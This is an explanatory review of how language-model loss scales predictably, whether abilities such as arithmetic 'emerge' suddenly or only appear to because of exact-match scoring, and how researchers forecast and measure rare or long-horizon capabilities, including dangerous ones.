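# Scaling and Dangerous Capabilities: Whether They Appear Unpredictably, and How to Measure Them

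## What scaling predicts, and why it might bring dangerous surprises

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers improve these models largely by scaling, which means using more computation, more data or a bigger network in training, or letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. As developers scale up training, the model's average error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve that they can estimate in advance. They have had much less success predicting which tasks a model will manage at a given point on that curve. For example, some early large models could add three-digit numbers, although their smaller predecessors had almost always failed.

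An unexpected improvement in arithmetic is unlikely to hurt anyone. The concern in AI safety is that the ability to break into computer systems, or to guide someone through making a biological weapon, might appear just as unexpectedly, in a model whose developer had not tested for it well enough.

### How developers train and score a model

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make that token slightly more probable next time. Programmers choose the learning procedure and the data, but they don't enter facts or skills by hand. As CSET,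 a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains, they find out what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. Post-training covers everything after next-token prediction, including reinforcement learning on tasks.

Researchers count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. They commonly estimate six FLOPs per parameter per token. Delphi, for example, is an open family of models for research on scaling. Its largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, according to the Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models. The estimate for the largest model is therefore 6 × 25 billion × 600 billion, or 9 × 10²² FLOPs, close to the 10²³ that its makers state.

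Researchers usually measure how well pretraining has gone by the model's loss, where lower is better. To compute it, they run the model on text it has not trained on and record the probability it gave to each correct next token. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which gives the loss in nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. With a probability of one tenth, the loss would be 2.30, and with a probability of one, it would be zero.

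A benchmark is a narrower measure, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K has school math word problems. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses will score about 25 percent, which researchers call chance level. Chance level is close to zero when the model must produce a number or a program.

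### The scaling law

When researchers train a series of models with more and more computation and plot the loss of each, the points lie close to a curve of this form:

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

C is the training computation and L(C) is the resulting loss. L0 is the loss that would remain however large the training run, because no reader of a text can always know its next word. The positive numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to the observed runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that a tenfold increase in computation multiplies the excess loss, the part above L0, by 10^(−b). It adds that the curve holds over a limited range, for the family of models on which the researchers measured it.

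*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), a technical report from a European project that builds open language models, gives, for example, the fitted curve L(C) = 1.030 + 60.894·C^(−0.084). For a run of 10²⁰ FLOPs, C^(−0.084) is 10^(−1.68), or 0.0209. Multiplying by 60.894 gives an excess loss of 1.27, and adding the floor of 1.030 gives a loss of 2.30. The same steps for larger runs give the other rows.

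| Training computation (FLOPs) | Excess loss | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.27 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 10²¹ | 1.05 | 2.08 | 12.5% |
| 10²² | 0.86 | 1.89 | 15% |

Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the excess loss by about 18 percent. Halving the excess would take 2^(1/0.084) times the computation, or roughly 3,800 times. The loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, so the table doesn't show whether the 10²² model can do long division.

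The formula assumes that the developer splits the computation sensibly between a bigger network and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied this split in 2022 by training over 400 models, then used the result to build a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and refitted the curve. They confirmed the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so that doubling the parameters means doubling the tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this steady ratio to loss falling at nearly the same rate with parameters as with tokens.

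The fitted formula itself held up less well. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and correcting this moved the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. The floor also depends on which formula is used. The OpenEuroLLM team fitted two different formulas to the same training runs and got floors of 1.42 and 1.03, so it is safer to treat L0 as a by-product of the fit than as a measured property of language.

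### Four meanings of "emergent"

Researchers, journalists and members of the US Congress have all discussed "emergent" abilities of language models. They have meant at least four things by the word:

- The developer did not explicitly train the model for the ability.
- Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it.
- The ability appears suddenly, over a small increase in scale.
- Nobody could have predicted it by extending the results of smaller models.

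*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the term popular, conflates several of these. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. CSET points out that this definition mentions neither suddenness nor surprise, although the paper's claims depend on both. A five-year-old cannot play professional basketball and some adults can, but few people would call the change sudden or mysterious.

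GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in 2020, shows that an ability can be emergent in one sense but not in others. It set records on TriviaQA and PIQA, two question-answering benchmarks, with only a few examples in its prompt and no training aimed at either. Its ability was emergent if the word means "not explicitly trained for". But the scores rose smoothly and predictably with scale, as Wei and colleagues themselves note, so the ability was neither sudden nor unpredicted, and there was no model size at which it was simply missing.

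Long addition is nearly the reverse case. Researchers deliberately trained models to add eight-digit numbers by writing out the intermediate steps, but the method helped only models trained with more than about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

Emergence also has an older meaning, from complexity science. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reviewed the claims of emergence from that standpoint and would rather drop most of them. In complexity science, a property is emergent when a system organizes itself so that a shorter description is enough to predict its behavior, just as engineers can work with the pressure and flow of water and ignore the molecules. The property doesn't have to appear abruptly. CSET uses a looser version of this idea and concludes that everything a neural network can do is emergent, because programmers design only the network's simple structure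 and its learning procedure. Both uses of the word are reasonable, but neither helps a developer who wants to know whether an ability will appear without warning.

For that purpose, it is useful to combine two of the tests and call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict it. A separate term, capability jump, means a large rise in a measured score over a small increase in scale or time, whatever the cause. Researchers have not settled on this usage. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks emergent on a pass-or-fail score but gradual on a finer one.

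### The evidence of 2022

Two papers from 2022 supplied most of the original evidence. In the first, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) called it a paradox that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. Their plainest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 percent.

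They gave two more examples. Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored under 30 percent on MMLU in every version below 6 billion parameters, barely above guessing, and reached 60 percent at 280 billion. Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6 percent of problems to 13 percent when they doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The larger model still failed on 87 percent of problems, so it had hardly gained a new skill, and this jump is less impressive than the other two.

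Ganguli and colleagues compared the smooth change in a model's loss to seasonal averages, and the sudden jumps in its abilities to daily weather. A single task makes up a tiny part of all the text that a model can produce, so performance on it can change fast while the average hardly moves. The comparison shows how smooth loss and sudden jumps can coexist, but not why any particular ability jumps, and they said they did not know when or why this happens.

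Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected many more cases a few months later. They plotted benchmark scores against training computation for five families of models and looked for the point where each score rose above chance.

| Task | First model clearly above chance | Training computation (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10²² |
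| The same arithmetic | LaMDA, 68 billion | 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The paper's best example of real surprise is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suggested that the cause might be the model's design, which processes text in only one direction, and recommended training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model of the old design, and it scored well above chance. GPT-3's developers had examined the failure and did not foresee that more scale would be enough.

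These figures are less precise than they look. The GPT-3 versions with 13 and 175 billion parameters differ in computation by a factor of about thirteen, with no version in between, and the PaLM versions on either side of the Word in Context result differ by a factor of about ten. A "sudden" improvement is therefore one that happened somewhere within roughly a tenfold increase in computation. The threshold for a given task also varies between model families. LaMDA required five times as much computation as GPT-3 to do arithmetic, and a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where larger models had not, perhaps because of better training data.

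On six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer, and found that it was already rising in small models whose scores were flat. Critics later argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, but wrote that the rising probability did not let them predict when the score would start to rise.

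Leading models can now do these tasks easily, but the papers still matter because they made a curious benchmark result a safety concern. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities absent from smaller models might appear in larger ones, and Wei and colleagues listed deception and the synthesis of harmful content among possible "emergent risks".

### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable catastrophic harm, whether a person uses it or the model acts on its own. The standard examples are advanced cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and automated AI research, which could speed up the arrival of the others. A model can have dangerous capabilities without being inclined to cause harm. Even a perfectly obedient model could enable a catastrophe if the wrong person gave it orders.

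Such abilities are harder to measure than addition. CSET describes an experiment in which the RAND Corporation had groups of researchers plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The groups spent hundreds of hours making and scoring the plans, and the models of that period did not seem to help. Researchers cannot repeat such a trial for every size of model and draw a curve through the results. Partial success also counts for less here than in most benchmarks. A program that almost breaks into a server leaves the server safe, so developers most need to know when a model goes from almost succeeding to succeeding.

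### The argument for dangerous surprises

Ganguli and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument, and CSET gives much of the rest. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Developers can predict the loss of a larger model before they train it.
2. They cannot predict particular abilities from that loss.
3. Some of the abilities that they cannot predict are dangerous.
4. Tests on the finished model may miss such an ability.
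5. So a developer may hold a dangerous model without knowing it.

The conclusion would follow without premise 1, because developers would know even less if loss were unpredictable too. Premise 1 explains why developers keep training larger models. Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable loss makes a huge training run look like a sound investment, so developers keep spending while the specific results stay uncertain.

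The other premises have to hold for the same ability at the same time. If a developer fails to forecast a hacking ability but finds it in testing a week later, the surprise is brief and the developer can still act before release. If the tests miss the ability but the forecast predicted it, the developer has a reason to distrust the tests. The danger arises when the forecast and the tests both fail. This could well happen, since a developer who does not expect an ability has less reason to build a good test for it. The conclusion is also only about what may happen. How worried anyone should be depends on how often the two failures coincide, which can't be settled by reasoning from the premises.

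**Premise 1 is that loss is predictable.** The best evidence comes from forecasts that a team publishes before the training run. The Marin Community published one for Delphi that came within 0.2 percent of the largest model's final loss, based on runs that had used 300 times less computation. Accuracy evidently depends on how carefully the forecast is made. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The team's own was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149. The larger error is substantial, since 0.15 nats is the difference between a run of 10²² FLOPs and one of 10²³ on the OpenEuroLLM curve.

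In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published series of training runs and searched for curves that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit did. When the curves were extended to much larger scales, their estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. So the premise holds for a team that keeps to one training recipe, fits with care and checks its forecast against larger runs, but a formula alone guarantees much less.

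**Premise 2 is that abilities do not follow from loss.** Simple arithmetic shows one sense in which this is true. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and that a model's probability for the correct token in those places rises from 1 percent to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens drops by 4.5 nats, but the average loss drops by only 0.000045, about 1/400 of the average error of the Delphi team's forecast. A model could therefore acquire the skill completely without a visible change in its loss curve.

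Other forecasting methods have weakened the premise that abilities appear unpredictably. Benchmark scores alone are a poor guide when small models all score near zero. Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs stay near chance, even while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead gave small models part of the solution and measured how their scores rose with the amount of help. Using runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, it forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more computation to within 3 percentage points, while the ordinary method missed by 13. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula can predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the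 amount of training computation.

Both results count against the claim that abilities are unpredictable in principle. But the hinting method usually needs worked solutions, and both methods need an existing benchmark, so neither can predict a score for an ability that nobody thought to measure.

**Premise 3: some of the unpredicted abilities are dangerous.** Experts can test models directly on hacking or laboratory planning, as RAND did, and researchers can check whether risky behavior grows with scale. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports a check of the second kind on 255 small models, none trained with more than 10²⁰ FLOPs. Risks connected with capability and influence increased during pretraining, but adversarial risks did not. The models were far too weak to hurt anyone, so the result shows only the direction of the trend. The premise also requires some dangerous abilities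 to be hard to forecast. This hasn't been demonstrated, but there is reason to suspect it of abilities made up of many steps that must all succeed, such as a complete cyberattack, because small models will score zero on them and leave no trend to extend.

**Premise 4: tests may miss an ability.** Although a test can show that a model has an ability, a failure doesn't easily establish that the model lacks it, because the testers may simply have asked badly. Testers can try to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. This is called elicitation, and its effects can be large. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks the model to work step by step. This made models much better at mathematics with no further training, so anyone who had tested them without it had underestimated them.

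Ganguli and colleagues add that a language model accepts any input on any subject, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone asks about them. They demonstrated this by having models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose and one the models weren't built for. Evidence for this premise would be a gap between what testers first measured and what others later got out of the same model. Premise 4 is probably the best supported of the four.

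**Developers may therefore have models with abilities they do not know about.** A dated case in which somebody discovered an ability in a model already in use would confirm this directly. There are harmless cases. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and Wei and colleagues list among its abilities step-by-step reasoning without a worked example in the prompt, which they credit to a paper from 2022. For dangerous abilities, the closest case is a delay in testing. According to CSET, researchers took almost a year after the release of GPT-4 to design and run trials of whether it helped with biological weapons. The results were reassuring, but the public had already been using the model for most of that year. Besides being harmless, the GPT-3 case is an imperfect precedent because hardly anyone in 2020 was looking for step-by-step reasoning, whereas developers now deliberately search for hacking and biological-weapons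 abilities.

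## How scoring rules make steady progress look sudden

The jumps that researchers collected in 2022 were all in test scores. A score depends on both what the model wrote and the rule for marking it, and some rules turn slow progress into a sudden rise. Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares this to an athlete in training who can jump a little higher every week. A coach who records only whether the athlete clears a one-meter hurdle will record weeks of failures and then a sudden change to successes.

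In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the reported jumps in language models were steady progress that looked sudden, mainly because the scoring rules gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. Small test sets add to the effect, because a tester with few questions can't tell a very low success rate from zero.

### From single tokens to whole answers

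Their argument starts from the scaling law. Suppose that the models in a family differ only in their number of parameters, N, and that their average loss on the tokens of the correct answers falls as a power of N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Because loss is a negative logarithm, undoing the logarithm gives p, the chance of getting one token right:

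p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This chance rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the marker awards a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact-match score = p^L

A more lenient scoring rule could count the wrong tokens instead. The average count is L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar measure, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that would have to be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

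The table shows both rules applied to answers of 50 tokens. The last column gives the range in which a tester's result on 100 questions would fall about 95 percent of the time.

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Perfect answers | Perfect answers on a 100-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 0 to 2 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% | 3 to 13 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% | 27 to 46 |
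| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% | 51 to 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of wrong tokens falls tenfold, while the share of perfect answers grows more than a hundredfold. A test of 100 questions is also too short to measure the model in the first row reliably. A model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of scoring zero on it.

Weaker models would almost certainly score zero as well. At a per-token accuracy of 0.85, about one answer in 3,400 is perfect, and at 0.80 about one in 70,000. A tester who plots five models with accuracies of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 will therefore probably see three scores of zero, then 8 percent and 60 percent. The graph would not show that the average number of wrong tokens per answer fell from ten to five across the first three models.

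Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. Someone who forgets to carry a one is likely to get the next digit wrong too. When mistakes cluster, perfect answers are more common than p^L implies, so the formula shows the general shape of the curve but can't be used to calculate actual scores.

There is also a limit to how much of a jump the formula can explain. The logarithm of the exact-match score is −L × (N/c)^α. On the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic axis, a larger L shifts the whole curve toward bigger models without changing its shape. How abruptly the score climbs depends on α, which reflects how fast the model is improving at those particular tokens.

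GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8 to 80 percent as the model grew by a factor of 13. The negative logarithms of those scores are 2.53 and 0.22, so according to the formula, the loss on the digits of the answer fell by a factor of 11. Loss on general text falls far more slowly. On the OpenEuroLLM curve, for example, a tenfold increase in computation removes only about 18 percent of the excess loss. The scoring rule can explain why the smaller versions of GPT-3 appeared unable to add, but not why addition improved so much faster than the prediction of general text.

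### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 because the public could query it. Four sizes were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" makes three predictions that should hold if the scoring rule causes the jump. Marking the same answers by edit distance should remove the jump. Asking many more questions should reveal that the small models sometimes succeed even under exact match. Longer answers should lower the exact-match score roughly as p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens, but raise the edit distance roughly in proportion to their length.

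All three predictions held. For answers of four or five digits, scoring by exact match produced the familiar flat line and sudden rise, while scoring the same outputs by edit distance showed steady improvement. On a larger set of questions, every model, including the smallest, did better than chance.

This is good evidence that the small models had some ability even though they scored zero. It is weaker evidence that progress was smooth throughout, because there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Four points can look smooth on a graph even if ability changes abruptly within that 26-fold gap.

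### The survey of BIG-Bench

For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks with about 40 metrics. They reasoned that if jumps come from the models, a task that shows a jump should show it under any sensible metric, but if they come from scoring, they should cluster under a few metrics.

They used an existing formula, the emergence score, to find candidates. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest results in a model family, divided by the typical step from one model size to the next (strictly, the square root of the median squared step). Suppose five models score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60. The range is 58 and the typical step is 1, so the emergence score is 58. If the five models instead climb evenly from 2 to 60, the typical step is 14.5 and the emergence score is 4.

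At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence by this formula. Because a high value only suggests a jump, the paper also checked a list of jumps that Wei had identified by hand. Those jumps appeared under 4 metrics, and more than 92 percent of them appeared under either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model puts more probability on the correct option than on any other.

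Multiple-choice grade can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. On a question with two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.49 gets no credit, and a slightly better model that gives it 0.51 gets full credit. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

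The 92 percent figure would mean little if BIG-Bench used those two metrics for nearly everything, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it often scores a task by several metrics, and that the others mostly show no jump. They also warn that a search across 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families will turn up some apparent jumps by chance. Those numbers multiply to 88,000 combinations, though the paper gives the total as about a million.

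### Making jumps on purpose

In the last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues took image models, in which nobody had reported sudden abilities, and tried to make abilities appear suddenly by choosing the scoring rule.

In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks appeared, at suitable cutoffs, to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving a point only when a network classified every character in a set correctly.

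These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but they don't show that one caused any particular jump in a language model.

### What the paper claimed

The paper's title and publicity overstated its conclusions. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The institute's article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

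In their limitations section, Schaeffer and colleagues say that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, but that others may really appear abruptly. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they never rescored PaLM's answers on Word in Context, the best example of surprise from 2022. They also ran no experiments on hacking, biology or any other dangerous capability.

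Later work supports a modest version of the claim that scoring rules make steady progress look sudden. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures such as the loss on individual examples. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends checking the scoring rule first. It advises anyone who thinks they have found an emergent ability to switch to a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts and remove the worked examples. A jump that remains after these checks deserves to be taken more seriously.

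### Finding success rates near zero

A model that scores zero on a test may still have a small chance of success. To detect it, a tester can write more questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, or let the model try each question many more times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the second approach. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question, checking each one, until r of them are correct. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. If r is 2 and the second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 1 in 20,000. To limit computation, Hu, Liu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped the attempts, typically at 100,000.

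These estimates are rough, and stopping at the first success makes them too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. If the true rate is 1 percent, such estimates average 4.7 percent. They are still far more informative than a row of zeros. Hu and colleagues found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models, and these rose steadily with model size.

They then trained two series of models on different data, with sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and tried to predict the score of the largest from the models with up to 1.5 billion. Their formula, exp(−c·N^(−α)), has the same form as the exact-match score above, with the answer's length absorbed into c. They fitted it once to the average score on each task and once to each question separately. For questions that the small models hardly ever solved, the separate fits also used the loss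 on a reference answer. In HumanEval the model writes short programs, and in Emoji Movie it names a film from a string of emojis.

| Task | Actual score, 2.4 billion parameters | Forecast from averages | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
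| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights an error of 0.05 percent, which is the first row and the smallest of the four. On Emoji Movie, the question-by-question forecast was off by 19 percent, which is still impressive for a task on which even the largest model would score zero in about three out of four ordinary 100-question tests.

But the forecasts didn't extend very far. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because Hu and colleagues scaled the training text in proportion, took about 2.6 times as much computation to train. It still failed at least 94 percent of the time on every task. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can track an ability at success rates too low for other tests to detect, but not that anyone can forecast the rise from those rates to reliable success. The method also requires tasks on which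 guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple choice.

Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model must pick up a deliberately odd pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success improved faster and faster relative to the formula, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so part of the curve was missing.

The researchers proved that if each step in a long chain of reasoning follows the formula at its own rate, overall progress slows relative to the formula, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then holds back the whole chain. Long chains therefore don't explain why progress is faster than the formula predicts. The researchers suspect that different mechanisms inside the model compete to solve the task and that a better one gradually takes over. The evidence for this is thin, since they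 only showed that a curve with two mechanisms fits the data better.

### When only complete success does harm

Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and all of them must work. Exact match is then the appropriate score, because it gives credit only when every step is right. If a model improves from 95 to 99 percent success per step, its chance of completing the attack rises from 8 to 60 percent. The model has become much more dangerous, so it would be wrong to call the jump in its score a mirage.

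Wei makes this objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* with an addition problem. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 may be closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would provide little evidence of whether the model can add. Barak also thinks that changing the metric does not eliminate emergence, because reasoning often consists of steps that must all succeed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper about capability gaps between countries, makes the more general point that the right metric depends on how a model's usefulness changes as its measured capability rises.

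The objection is correct about which score matters, but it does not refute the main finding of Schaeffer and colleagues. A sudden rise can still be foreseeable. An evaluator who knows that a task takes 50 independent steps, and who has seen accuracy per step go from 0.90 to 0.95 over two models, can work out that a 50% chance of completing the task requires accuracy of about 0.986 per step. The argument for dangerous surprises requires a rise that nobody foresaw. That evaluator has good reason to record both the sharp score, which measures the danger, and the smooth score, which gives warning of it.

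The objection also depends on the attacker getting only one try. A model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time will probably score zero on a 100-question test. But if an attacker can easily repeat independent attempts, the same model has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 500. The model can therefore be dangerous well before its test score jumps.

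Real attempts are not fully independent, because a target that resists the first hundred attacks may well resist the rest. For some harms, failure also limits further attempts. An intruder who trips an alarm may not get another chance, and a failed laboratory experiment can use up weeks. The relevant measure is therefore the chance of complete success within the number of attempts the attacker can realistically make. Neither exact match on one attempt nor partial credit captures this for every threat.

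### Whether a smooth metric helps anyone forecast

After a score jumps, an analyst with about 40 metrics to choose from can usually find one that was rising smoothly all along, but a developer needs to know beforehand which one to watch. Wei concedes that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it predicted the score people care about, but wrote in 2023 that there was no substantial evidence of this.

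Wei adds that a smooth substitute metric doesn't always exist. On a task that involves writing words in the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a sharp kink. In another example, several metrics that give partial credit jump at the same model size.

Wei's complaint about forecasting was fair at the time but is less so now. The forecasts by Hu and colleagues were an early response, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) attempted longer-range ones in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The models tried each problem many times, and the researchers calculated pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They then held out the result of the model trained with the most compute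 and predicted it from the results of models trained with less.

On GSM8K, the predictions for 1 and 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target model's computation. The remaining error was around 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the success rate. If the true rate is 5 percent, the forecast would fall between about 4 and 7 percent. That would be accurate enough for planning, and the predictions extrapolate over a much larger range of computation than in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

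Beyond that range the fits became unreliable, and even the full fit shouldn't be extrapolated far. With the fewest attempts, it had a floor of about 2 on the negative logarithm of the success rate, which would cap that rate at 14 percent regardless of how much computation a developer used. Other models have since scored far above 14 percent on GSM8K. A formula that fits a family of weak models well can still be badly wrong about stronger ones.

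So smooth measures can now give advance warning, as the hinting method for GSM8K also showed, but only over limited distances and for tasks with an automatic check. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored results that were already known, so they did not demonstrate advance warning themselves. For forecasting, they recommended preferring continuous metrics or else collecting a great deal of data, but others had to test that advice.

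### Long tasks without a correct sequence of tokens

The p^L formula applies only when the model's answer can be compared, token by token, with a known correct one, as with a sum. Tasks for agents, which are models that use tools and take many actions to reach a goal, usually have no single correct sequence of tokens. Two agents can break into the same computer by different routes, and one of them may make a mistake, notice it and recover.

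Task length can be measured in steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete if every step succeeds with the same probability p and no mistake is ever repaired. The longest task that the model completes with probability s then has ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a 50 percent success rate, a model with 99 percent accuracy per step can complete a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy can complete about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer, so progress that looks negligible on short tests can make a large difference on long ones.

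They then tested whether p stays constant and found that it doesn't. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn would have a 50 percent chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns.

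Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the text was getting longer and partly because errors in earlier turns led the models to make more errors in later ones. The researchers found this second effect by planting errors in the record of earlier turns. It did not occur in models that reasoned at length before answering.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a related effect in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were identical in the short and long versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. An evaluator who measures per-step accuracy p on short tasks and raises it to a higher power will therefore tend to overestimate success on long tasks of this kind.

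Researchers can also plot success against the time a skilled human needs for the task, instead of counting steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time. This is the p^L formula with minutes in place of tokens. If it holds, an agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks of one length should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that these curves can't establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve as a declining risk.

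Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks carry a constant 1 percent risk of failure per step and the other half 10 percent. Average success is 30.5 percent at 50 steps. If every task had the same constant risk, success at 100 steps would be 30.5 percent squared, or 9 percent. It is 18 percent instead, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish such differences between tasks from a risk that declines within each task, but only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one. Zhao's experiments suggest that they may not be.

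Benchmark designers have found a practical replacement for token accuracy by giving credit for parts of the task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) scored agents on subtasks and found that many failed runs had made real progress. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts and emails, with an average of 27 checkpoints each. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8 percent of the partial credit but completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks.

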